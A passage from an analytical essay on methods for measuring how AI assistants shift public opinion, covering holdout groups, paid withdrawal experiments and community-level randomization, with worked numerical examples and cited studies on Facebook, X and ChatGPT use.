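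Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment changed the treatment it was supposed to measure. A developer that updates an assistant every few months would likewise measure the accumulated effect of many versions. That effect is the right basis for a penalty on the whole product, but it doesn't show which version caused the shift.

### Why the gap leaves out spillover

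Let Y(u, p) be average support among people whose own use is u, either 1 or 0, when the adoption share is p. The total effect is then Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). Adding and subtracting Y(0, 1) splits it in two:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the direct effect of using an assistant when everyone else uses one, and the second is the spillover at full adoption. A small holdout group supplies Y(0, p) and the users supply Y(1, p), with p close to 1 in both cases, so the difference between them estimates the direct effect. Estimating the spillover would require people who live where p is 0, and neither group includes any.

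In the running example, a 1% holdout leaves p at 0.99, and other people's use adds 4 × 0.99 = 3.96 points to everyone's support:

held-out people: 52 + 3.96 = 55.96%

users: 52 + 3 + 3.96 = 58.96%

The gap between users and the held-out group is 3 points. The spillover of about 4 points cancels out because it affects both groups. A developer who used the held-out group's 55.96% as the estimate for a world without AI would set the baseline almost 4 points too high. Holding out more people would not help, because the gap is the same at every level of adoption. Measuring the spillover requires varying adoption among the people around someone, which is the purpose of assigning whole communities.

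Both precedents have this limitation. Twitter users kept off the ranked feed still read posts shared by people who used it, so Huszár and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot give an unbiased estimate of the causal effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their result as what one user would experience if they stopped seeing ads while everyone else still saw them.

### When the gap is a lower bound

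A gap that is too small can still be useful if the developer knows the direction of the error. When the direct effect and spillover have the same sign, the gap is a lower bound on the size of the total effect. The developer could then say that assistants moved opinion by at least 3 points. Huszár and colleagues reason this way about ranking. They expect influence between users to shrink the observable differences, so their figures probably understate its effect.

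However, the direct effect and the spillover can have opposite signs. Suppose an assistant persuades its users to support a flood barrier, and they fill local forums with posts in favor of it. Other residents notice that the posts sound alike, suspect a campaign, and turn against the barrier. The table holds the direct effect at 3 points and varies the spillover at full adoption.

| Spillover | Total effect | Gap measured by the holdout | Error |
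|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +7 points | +3 points | too small |
| −2 points | +1 point | +3 points | three times too large |
| −5 points | −2 points | +3 points | wrong direction |

In the Facebook study, ads may have had opposite effects on individual users and on consumers as a whole. For an individual user, ads appeared to lower Facebook's value slightly, if they changed it at all. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that less effective digital advertising raised product prices and market concentration in the United States, and they expect at least some of these wider effects to make ads more valuable to consumers. Ads could therefore benefit consumers overall even though the holdout would detect only the small loss to individual users.

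Researchers cannot determine the sign of the spillover from the holdout's data alone. In simulations such as the one by Tsirtsis and colleagues, AI-edited posts pull readers in the same direction as the edits, which makes it plausible that the spillover and the direct effect have the same sign when the AI's slant is consistent. Without such independent evidence, "at least 3 points" depends on an assumption about how people react to each other.

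### How many people a holdout needs

An opinion survey needs large groups because yes-or-no answers vary so much from person to person. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × P(1 − P) / d²

P is the level of support and d is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. For 1 point at 50% support, the result is

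n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 39,200

Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied their standard error by the same 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) to get $3.18. Because d is squared, detecting the 3-point gap in the running example would take about 4,400 people per group, while detecting a half-point gap would take 156,800. The held-out group can be smaller if the developer surveys more users, but even with unlimited users, it needs 19,600 people to detect a 1-point gap.

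The Facebook sample had about 39,700 people who saw ads and 13,400 who did not. With these numbers, a survey on a policy with 50% support could detect a difference between the two groups as small as about 1.4 points. Weighting the answers would make the survey less precise than this.

Low response rates make the required holdout much larger. Of the held-out Facebook users who saw the survey invitation, 3.1% completed it. At that rate, getting 39,200 answers means showing the invitation to about 1.26 million held-out people. If the holdout is 1% of users, the service needs at least 126 million users, and only a few assistants are that large. A panel recruited before launch would probably have a higher response rate, but the developer would have to pay for it and keep in touch with its members for years.

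### Held-out people who use AI anyway

People kept off one AI assistant can still use another. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 weekly ChatGPT users who work on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Among those who had donated their chat histories, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month. These were keen users who had not lost access to anything, but the figure suggests that many held-out people would readily find a substitute.

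If a share c of the held-out group uses a rival with the same slant, the gap in the running example shrinks to 3 × (1 − c) points. When c is three quarters, the gap is only 0.75 points, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people, or about 69,700 per group. When everyone in the held-out group switches, the gap is zero, which is the correct effect of withholding that one product but badly underestimates the effect of AI as a whole.

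A standard correction is to divide the gap by the difference in use that the assignment created. Here 100% of users and 75% of held-out people use some assistant, so the corrected effect is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. The correction also multiplies the random error by four and assumes that the rival assistant has the same effect as the developer's. The result applies only to people who would go without AI if the developer refused them access, and they may be less impressionable than the rest. Dropping the held-out people who found a rival would be worse, because the remaining group would again be self-selected.

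AI also reaches people who never seek out an assistant, through summaries in search results and software that employers provide. Twitter's control group had a similar problem, because it had no personalized ranking in the main feed but still received recommendations in search, trends and notifications. Suppose AI summaries alone produce 1 point of the 3-point direct effect in held-out people, but have no further effect on chatbot users, who have already seen the same claims. The gap between the groups then falls to 2 points.

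Even a held-out person who avoided AI completely would still get information from other sources. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that British participants who questioned a chatbot about politics learned as much as those who searched the internet. Comparing users with a held-out group therefore measures an assistant's effect relative to the sources people would otherwise use. A penalty needs this comparison, provided that those sources haven't themselves come to depend on AI.

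### People who leave and answers that never arrive

The analyst can compare only the people who still answer surveys years later. If the assistant affects who answers, the remaining groups are no longer alike, despite the random assignment.

Even a small amount of dropout can badly distort the comparison between users and the held-out group. In the running example, support in the held-out group is 55.96%. If a tenth of its supporters stop answering while all its opponents and all the users continue, the group loses less than 6% of its members. But its measured support falls to about 53.3%, and the gap between it and the users grows from 3 points to 5.6. If a tenth of the opponents leave instead, measured support rises to 58.5% and the gap almost disappears.

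Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether ads had driven annoyed users away. If so, the ads group should have had newer accounts on average, but its accounts were slightly older. The median ages differed by only 11 days, and a typical account was more than 11 years old. The researchers then tested what would happen if they added enough hypothetical long-standing users to the no-ads group to close this gap, giving them all either the lowest or the highest valuation. The result stayed statistically insignificant either way. But the no-ads group answered the survey more often (3.1% against 2.4%), and the researchers used weights to correct for such differences.

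Dropout may be more closely tied to the outcome when the outcome is a belief. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, randomly assigned Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued against it, to read a list of facts, or to talk with the AI about something else. In one of the two experiments, they found some evidence that whether people returned for a survey about a month later was related to both their assigned condition and their beliefs after the first session. Researchers can give more weight to participants who resemble the missing ones, but this corrects only for traits they have measured. A group kept off an assistant for five years would have far more time to lose people unevenly.

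### Survey answers written with AI

A survey may also record the assistant's opinion instead of the respondent's. People who use AI all day are more likely to let it fill in a questionnaire, so this error affects users' answers more than those of people kept off the system.

Estimates of how many study participants use AI to write their answers vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tracked typing and pasting by 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific had AI help with at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for paid online tasks. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions.

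Other researchers look for AI agents that complete an entire survey. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests designed to expose such agents. The tests also flagged 2.4% of people who took the survey in person, so some failures are false alarms. A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. But the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

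The direct evidence from Sehgal and colleagues is more useful for a holdout. They matched the 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions to online studies and found AI help in 1.00% of the submissions. The rate did not rise in more than three years. Of the affected submissions, 55% involved AI help with subjective answers such as attitudes or preferences, and about half involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, so people also use AI for tick-box opinion questions. Each increase of one standard deviation in daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds of AI help. The true rate may be higher, because they could not see the workers' use of other AI services.

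In the running example, suppose that AI-written answers support the policy 70% of the time. If AI writes 1% of users' answers and 0.5% of held-out people's, the measured gap is 3.04 points, and the error is negligible. With shares of 10% and 2%, the gap is 3.8 points. If AI-written answers supported the policy only 40% of the time, those same shares would give a gap of 1.4 points. An overstated gap seems more likely than an understated one when the assistant that wrote the answers also caused the shift, since the answers and the shift would reflect the same slant.

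Such a distortion has already appeared in survey data. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, and respondents who failed their tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On the Mechanical Turk panel, removing the flagged responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which no longer differed significantly from the in-person result. A holdout study could apply the same tests to both groups, but this would remove more users than held-out people and might unbalance the groups again. In-person interviews avoid that problem, but they would be very expensive with 39,200 people in each group.

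### No published holdout for an AI assistant

As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to have disclosed a long-term holdout that measures opinion. One may exist privately, since Facebook's holdout had been running for eleven years when the 2024 working paper appeared. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand how AI affects politics. Published persuasion experiments are much shorter than such a holdout. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, followed participants for about two weeks and called for studies lasting months or years.

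The best-known assistants have already launched, so it is too late to assign people at launch to groups with and without access. Their developers could still withhold access from some new users or from a new country, or withhold a major new feature from some users. Existing users could only stop using the assistants, and their past use might still affect their opinions.

### Whether it is fair to withhold an assistant

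Facebook's held-out users lost only ads, and Twitter's lost a ranking system that other users could switch off on their phones. Someone denied an assistant for five years might lose help with schoolwork, a job application or a medical question. If the tool is as useful as its makers claim, the developer would be harming randomly chosen people to study everyone else. Selecting people by hashing their ID numbers also doesn't involve asking for their consent. Ethics boards normally review such questions in university research, but none reviewed the Facebook study.

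Defenders of a holdout can reply that nobody yet knows whether years of use leave people better off, and that the same uncertainty justifies withholding new drugs from the control group in a medical trial. Companies already release products to some people before others, and a lottery is at least as fair as a waiting list. The developer could also ask for consent, pay participants and have an independent board stop the study if the held-out group falls behind. Paying 39,200 people $30 a month, close to what the median user wanted for giving up Facebook, would cost about $42 million over three years.

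This reply is reasonable for a study lasting a year or two, but it weakens as assistants become necessary for work and school. Its safeguards also affect the measurement. Asking for consent limits the study to people willing to go without AI, and many may refuse. Being able to use a competitor's assistant makes the study less of a burden on held-out people, but it also reduces the gap the study is meant to measure.

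A milder design gives the held-out group an assistant that answers neutrally. Nobody loses a useful tool, and participants don't need to know which version they have, so there should be less resentment and dropout. The comparison measures only the direct effect of the regular assistant's slant.

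## Experiments in which users stop

If a developer didn't set up a holdout group at launch, researchers can still pay existing users to stop. In a withdrawal experiment, they recruit people willing to give up a system for a few weeks, randomly choose which of them will, and ask everyone the same survey questions. The method works at any level of adoption and doesn't require the developer's help. However, it shows what happens when people stop using a system, while a penalty must be based on an estimate of what they would think if they had never used it.

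### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

In the largest experiment of this kind, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the United States who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week. This short break made the two groups' experiences more alike, which reduced the risk that people in one group would be more likely than those in the other to drop out or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

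The researchers measured most effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 is 5 points. Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. People off Facebook also scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on a quiz about recent news. They may have become better at rejecting false stories, but this result was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

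Political attitudes barely changed. Affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other, fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, and neither drop was statistically significant. For polarization on policy issues, the confidence intervals excluded effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. That equals 2 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly between two answers, so even this trial could have missed an effect of 1 point.

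Polarization also differs from the average opinion that a penalty uses. If Facebook made Democrats and Republicans alike 3 points more favorable to a policy, average support would rise by 3 points and polarization would not change. Vote share is closer to what a penalty measures. Leaving Facebook appeared to lower Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in the sample by 1.16 points, although the effect narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Gentzkow said the effect, if real, could change the result of a close election.

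Allcott and colleagues warn that they could estimate only the effect of individuals going five weeks without Facebook. Taking it away from everyone might also change what news outlets cover and how people get information. Economists call these general equilibrium effects, and a withdrawal experiment misses them for the same reason a holdout misses spillover.

The timing may matter too. In a smaller trial before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook for a month reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Gentzkow told SIEPR that people may hear so much about politics before a presidential election that social media adds little. He also thinks the platforms may have polarized people in earlier years. If so, people who left Facebook in 2020 may have kept attitudes they had already acquired there, and the near-zero results would not rule out that earlier effect.

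### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, tested whether people who turn off a feed algorithm return to the views they would have held without it. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Some switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

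The table shows how people who switched differed from people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Positive numbers mean a shift in the conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of all political attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
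| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All of the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. About 3,760 participants began on the ranked feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one, so the estimates for switching off were more precise, and a small sample does not explain the difference.

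Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so the activists' posts stay in the feed after the algorithm is switched off. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had never left the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts.

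But participants had chosen their original feeds. If those on the ranked feed were harder to persuade, the algorithm had never changed their views, so switching it off had no effect to reverse. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may still contribute to them. The experiment therefore gives strong reason to doubt withdrawal experiments but doesn't prove that they fail. A better test would switch the algorithm on for a random group and later switch it off for half of them.

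### What an assistant leaves behind

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving a platform completely can have political effects, as leaving Facebook did in 2018, because it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. An AI assistant has no list of followed accounts, and a person who stops using it receives nothing more from it. In this respect, stopping is closer to leaving Facebook than to changing a feed setting.

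However, an assistant can affect what people read long after they stop using it. Someone who asks it for good writing on housing policy may subscribe to a newsletter it recommends, which will keep arriving. Someone who cancelled a newspaper because the assistant summarized the news is unlikely to resubscribe for a six-week trial. People also remember its arguments and repeat them to friends, who expect them to keep the same view. If the trial gives people a neutral version of the assistant instead of none, its stored notes about each user may carry the old slant into its answers.

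In the running example at full adoption, support is 59% among users. Only a few people stop using assistants, and those who do still experience the full 4-point spillover, so the experiment can detect only the part of the 3-point direct effect that disappears during the trial. The table assumes a penalty weight w of 2.

| Share of the direct effect that reverses | Support among people who stop | Measured gap | Penalty |
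|---|---|---|---|
| None, as on X | 59% | 0 points | 0 |
| One third | 58% | 1 point | 2 |
| All | 56% | 3 points | 6 |
| True world without AI | 52% | 7 points | 14 |

If a third of the direct effect reverses, the developer measures a gap of 1 point instead of 7. The experiment effectively estimates the future-inaction baseline, so it also does not penalize permanent changes in opinion.

A longer trial might help. Suppose the direct effect is 3 points, and half of what remains disappears every ten weeks after people stop. Researchers would then measure a change of 0.4 points after two weeks, about 1 point after six weeks, and 2.9 points after a year. But they would also measure 1 point after six weeks if a third of the effect vanished at once and the rest were permanent, and then waiting a year would add nothing. They would need several surveys over many months to distinguish these possibilities.

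### A trial that removed AI assistants

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have taken AI assistants away from users and measured their political opinions. In the closest study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day control group and met more people in person.

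Some effects continued after the trial. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, and new differences had appeared in their sense of competence and autonomy. A single survey on the last day would have missed the new differences, and the same could happen with opinions. People who had stopped for two weeks also reported using AI less than the control group afterward. Allcott and colleagues found the same pattern on Facebook, where people who had stayed off spent 23% less time than the control group after the payments ended.

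Some people in the trial's two-week group asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. They described this in 7.7% of the comments that Zhao and colleagues collected from the group about their social lives. When almost everyone uses an assistant, most of the people they ask will use one too. A person who stops may therefore hear the assistant's slant secondhand, perhaps more often than before, which would further reduce the measured gap.

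Adding questions about politics to such a trial would cost little, but the sample would have to be far larger. With the 500 people who completed the final survey, a comparison of yes-or-no answers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Detecting the 1-point gap in the running example would require about 39,200 people per group, according to the formula used for holdouts. At the rates Allcott and colleagues paid, that would cost nearly $7 million, not counting payment for surveys. Asking people's opinions both before and after the trial would reduce the number needed.

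### Users who refuse to stop

A withdrawal experiment can include only people willing to stop using a tool, and this group shrinks as the tool becomes more useful. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, describes how this spoiled one of its trials. In early 2025 it had asked experienced open-source developers to list their programming tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

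METR began a new round in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among developers who had also taken part in the original study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR regards these figures as very weak evidence because more developers declined to take part, as many no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

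The missing developers and tasks were probably those for which AI saved the most time, so METR believes its results underestimate the speedup. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away.

The same bias could affect studies of opinion. Suppose the direct effect is 5 points for the half of the population that relies heavily on assistants and 1 point for the half that uses them lightly, so the average is still 3. If every light user agrees to stop but only one heavy user in five does, the average direct effect among participants is about 1.7 points. If a third of that reverses when they stop, the measured gap is less than 0.6 points.

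However, the direction of the bias is less certain for opinions than for productivity. METR's developers refused because AI saved them time, and the trial was meant to measure that saving. People who depend on an assistant to write code or plan meals are not necessarily the ones whose politics it has changed. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the effect on loneliness did not vary with how long people used AI each day, although it was larger for those who had held a ChatGPT account longer.

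The social media trial also had a selective sample. Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million users, and about 53,000, or 0.5%, agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. Most of the rest never clicked on the invitation. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to correct for this, but weighting cannot adjust for unrecorded traits, such as how much a person would miss the platform.

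### Former users and people who never started

Even someone who stops completely may not become like a person who never used AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group of people an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. Those who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 73% in a control group that worked without AI throughout. They skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the control group.

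Part of this difference came from how the researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions. Anyone in the AI group could pass that check by copying the assistant's answers, so more of the weaker participants remained in that group. A second experiment tested everyone before the assistant appeared, and the difference shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65%.

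The tasks were fraction problems, attempted after about ten minutes of help, and annoyance at losing the assistant may account for some of the result. A four-week study at MIT is closer to public opinion. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were genuine, sometimes with a chatbot's help. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them thought they were improving. The study was small, and it compared participants with their own earlier scores, so fatigue or harder items may have contributed to the decline.

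If years of use have a similar effect, people in a withdrawal experiment will be worse at recognizing false news than people who never relied on an assistant. The measured gap will then depend on which false stories are circulating. Suppose one about the policy in the running example appears during the trial, and people who have stopped using AI are 15 points more likely to believe it than if they had never used AI. If believing it makes a person 20 points less likely to support the policy, support among those who stopped falls from 58% to 55%. If the story doesn't affect current users, because their assistants correct it, the gap grows from 1 point to 4. A false story in the policy's favor would make support higher among people who stopped than among users. The developer would then conclude that the assistant had lowered support for the policy, when it had raised it.

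Former users may also lack the information sources they had before they adopted an assistant. People who left Facebook did not make up for it with more television or online news. The control group reported getting political information an average of 26 times a week, and those who left reported about one time fewer. People who stopped using an assistant that had replaced their other sources would probably lose more information.

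### Secret use

People who agree to stop using AI don't always do so. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists AI use by people assigned to go without it as a threat to such trials. As in a holdout, this use shrinks the measured gap between the groups.

Allcott and colleagues had precise measurements of use because Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of people paid to stay away still logged in and looked at several posts. Before the trial, about 90% had used the platform daily, so the payments reduced daily use by roughly 83% compared with the control group. The researchers adjusted their estimates to show the effect of complete abstinence, much as a holdout study divides the gap between its groups by their difference in use.

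Researchers without a company's help see less of participants' AI use. Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. The extension also checked each person's recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on a phone. Among people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had no recorded violation and reported none. But participants could evade both the block and the check by using a different assistant on a phone. Blocking assistants' websites also doesn't remove AI summaries from search results or AI features from office software.

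Undetected use matters because the adjustment relies on the recorded compliance rate. Suppose stopping truly changes support by 1 point, but a quarter of the group told to stop keeps using assistants as usual, and the researchers detect only a fifth of those violations. The measured gap is 0.75 points, and dividing it by the recorded compliance rate of 95% raises it only to 0.79. Better monitoring would correct this error.

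Higher pay makes more people willing to take part and gives them a stronger reason to comply, but it can also give them a stronger reason to hide their AI use. Zhao and colleagues, for example, paid an $80 bonus only to people who stayed off AI for the full two weeks. The bonus may also have affected dropout. 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, whose bonus was less than $6. Paying for the surveys separately and relying on usage records rather than self-reports would reduce both problems.

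METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance. This may work for productivity, which can change as soon as someone loses a tool. But a shorter trial leaves less time for assistants' effect on opinions to fade. If half of the remaining effect disappears every ten weeks, cutting the trial from six weeks to two reduces the gap between groups from 1 point to 0.4, and detecting it would take about 260,000 people per group instead of 39,200.

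### Measuring the reversal while non-users remain

A withdrawal experiment would be more useful if researchers knew how much of the direct effect disappears when people stop using an assistant. To find out, they could recruit non-users, give some of them at random an assistant for several months, then take it away from a random half of those people. If the assistant raised support by 3 points and those who lost it ended up 2 points above those who never had it, a third of the effect would have reversed. Researchers could then multiply the gap in later withdrawal experiments by three, which in the running example turns the 1-point gap back into the 3-point effect.

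Experiments that introduce people to AI have to happen soon because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they become harder to run as fewer non-users remain. Many remaining non-users don't want to start, so they may respond differently from people who adopted assistants willingly.

Multiplying the gap by three also triples its random error. The reversal may also differ between people who have used AI for a few months and those who have used it for ten years, since views that someone has held for a decade and built a social life around will probably be harder to undo. Even a perfect correction leaves out the 4 points of spillover, which would fall only if the people around each participant also stopped, as they might during a national ban like Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT.

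## Randomized communities and gradual rollouts

Holdouts and withdrawal experiments miss spillover because nearly everyone around the participants keeps using assistants. Cluster randomization assigns whole groups of connected people at random instead of individuals, so it also changes assistant use among the people around each participant. If one town gets an assistant and another does not, most people's friends will use it in the first town but not in the second. The difference in opinion between the towns then includes part of the spillover. A gradual rollout can also capture spillover. The developer raises the share of people using the assistant in steps, measures average opinion at each step, and estimates what the average would be at 0% and 100% adoption.

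### How cluster randomization works

*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method for social networks. Researchers start with a map of who influences whom, such as a list of friendships, and divide it into groups with many ties within them and few between them. One algorithm picks a person, marks everyone within two steps (contacts and their contacts), then picks someone still unmarked and repeats this until everyone is marked. Each person joins the group of the nearest person picked. The researchers then toss one coin per group to decide whether all of its members get the product or none do.

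Some people will still have contacts in groups with the opposite assignment, so the analysis counts only people whose surroundings resemble one of the two worlds being compared. Under a strict rule, a person counts toward the world with assistants only if they and all their contacts have one, and toward the world without assistants only if neither they nor any of their contacts do. A looser rule might require three quarters of a person's contacts to share their assignment.

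Hardly anyone would satisfy the strict rule if researchers tossed a coin for each person. Someone with ten contacts would need eleven heads, a chance of 1 in 2,048. If researchers instead toss one coin per group, and she and her contacts belong to only three groups, she needs three heads, a chance of 1 in 8. The analyst weights each person by the inverse of this chance, so she counts eight times. Someone whose contacts all belong to his own group has a chance of 1 in 2 and counts twice. Without the weights, people with few contacts would be overrepresented because they qualify more often.

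Ugander and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average, provided that people who satisfy the rule respond as they would if everyone had the product. They also showed that its variance, the square of the standard error, grows exponentially with the number of contacts under individual coin tosses but only in proportion to that number under their grouping, at least in networks where each further step from a person multiplies the number of people within reach by no more than a fixed factor.

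Larger groups reduce variance only up to a point. Ugander and colleagues derived a formula for the variance under the strict rule when people are arranged in a circle, each with two neighbors. Groups of three reduce the variance by about a third compared with individual assignment. With groups of ten, almost all of this gain is gone, because there are fewer groups to randomize and chance matters more.

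An AI assistant has no list of its users' friends, so its developer would probably have to use towns, schools or workplaces as groups. *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) mentions this as an alternative to dividing up a friendship map.

### Less bias, more random error

The rule about contacts assumes that nobody further away matters. Eckles and colleagues consider this implausible for the very processes that cause spillover. If people respond to what their contacts do, they also respond, a step later, to what their contacts' contacts did, and the influence eventually crosses the whole network. So they asked whether assigning groups still helps when anyone can influence anyone. In their model, person i's expected outcome is

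aᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ zⱼ

where aᵢ is the outcome if nobody has the product, zⱼ is 1 if person j has it and 0 otherwise, and Bᵢⱼ is the amount by which j's use changes i's outcome. The total effect adds up every Bᵢⱼ and divides by the number of people. Individual assignment captures only the terms Bᵢᵢ, each person's effect on themselves. Group assignment also captures the terms in which i and j belong to the same group. If no Bᵢⱼ is negative, the gap between assigned and control groups is therefore at least as close to the total effect as the gap between individuals, however badly the researchers draw the groups.

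Assigning groups reduces bias but adds random error. Eckles and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations per setting on networks of 1,000 people. In a tightly clustered network with fairly strong influence between contacts, assigning groups reduced the overall error, which combines bias and random error, by about 40%. When influence was weak or the network had few natural clusters, the gain shrank, and in some settings the overall error rose. Counting only people with at least three quarters of their contacts in the same condition removed more bias, but it often added so much random error that comparing everyone gave a lower overall error.

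Some of this random error comes from how the network happens to be divided into groups. Any fixed grouping leaves some people with contacts in many groups, and these people almost never qualify for the analysis but carry huge weights when they do. Ugander and Yin (2020), in *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization*, solve this by choosing the grouping itself at random. In their example, one grouping gives two people chances of qualifying of 1 in 2 and 1 in 32, and another grouping reverses them. Under either grouping, the two people contribute 2 + 32 = 34 to the variance. Picking one of the two groupings at random gives each person a chance of about 27% and lowers their combined contribution to about 7.5.

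On an artificial network of 9,216 people, a standard weighted estimate missed the true effect by 15% with a fixed grouping and by less than 0.5% with random groupings. On a map of Facebook friendships among Stanford students in 2005, random groupings reduced the bias from 93% to under 20%, but increased random error so much that the overall error grew. The simulations also made the method's task easier by assuming that only direct contacts influence each other.

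### Influence that crosses community boundaries

Suppose that 60% of each person's contacts in the running example live in the same community, and that a random half of the communities get assistants. In those communities, the share of a person's contacts who use one is 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. In the control communities it is 20%. Support is therefore

communities with assistants: 52 + 3 + 4 × 0.8 = 58.2%

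control communities: 52 + 4 × 0.2 = 52.8%

The gap is 3 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.4 points, whereas the true total effect is 7 and a holdout would measure 3. The control communities are also a much better baseline than a holdout group. Their support is 52.8%, less than a point above the true 52%, while the holdout group's was almost 56%. If only a tenth of the communities had assistants, support in the control communities would be 52.16%.

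A share of 60% may be optimistic for people connected online. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (Chin, 2019) reports that the best grouping in a LinkedIn experiment kept only 35.59% of ties inside groups. At that share, the gap would be 4.4 points. Large online networks are hard to divide into separate groups because their users are so few steps apart. Chin notes that the average distance between two Facebook users was 3.5 steps in February 2016. He contrasts a dense network of Caltech students with 16 Chinese villages, which are easy to group because they have almost no ties to each other.

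Opinion also spreads through national media and the web, which maps of friendships leave out. An article researched with an assistant has readers in every town, and so does an AI-edited post that spreads across the web. Suppose half of the 4 spillover points arrive this way and half through personal contacts. The first 2 points reach both groups of communities equally and cancel out, so the gap is 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2 points. If all of the spillover came from national sources, the gap would be 3 points and assigning communities would have gained nothing.

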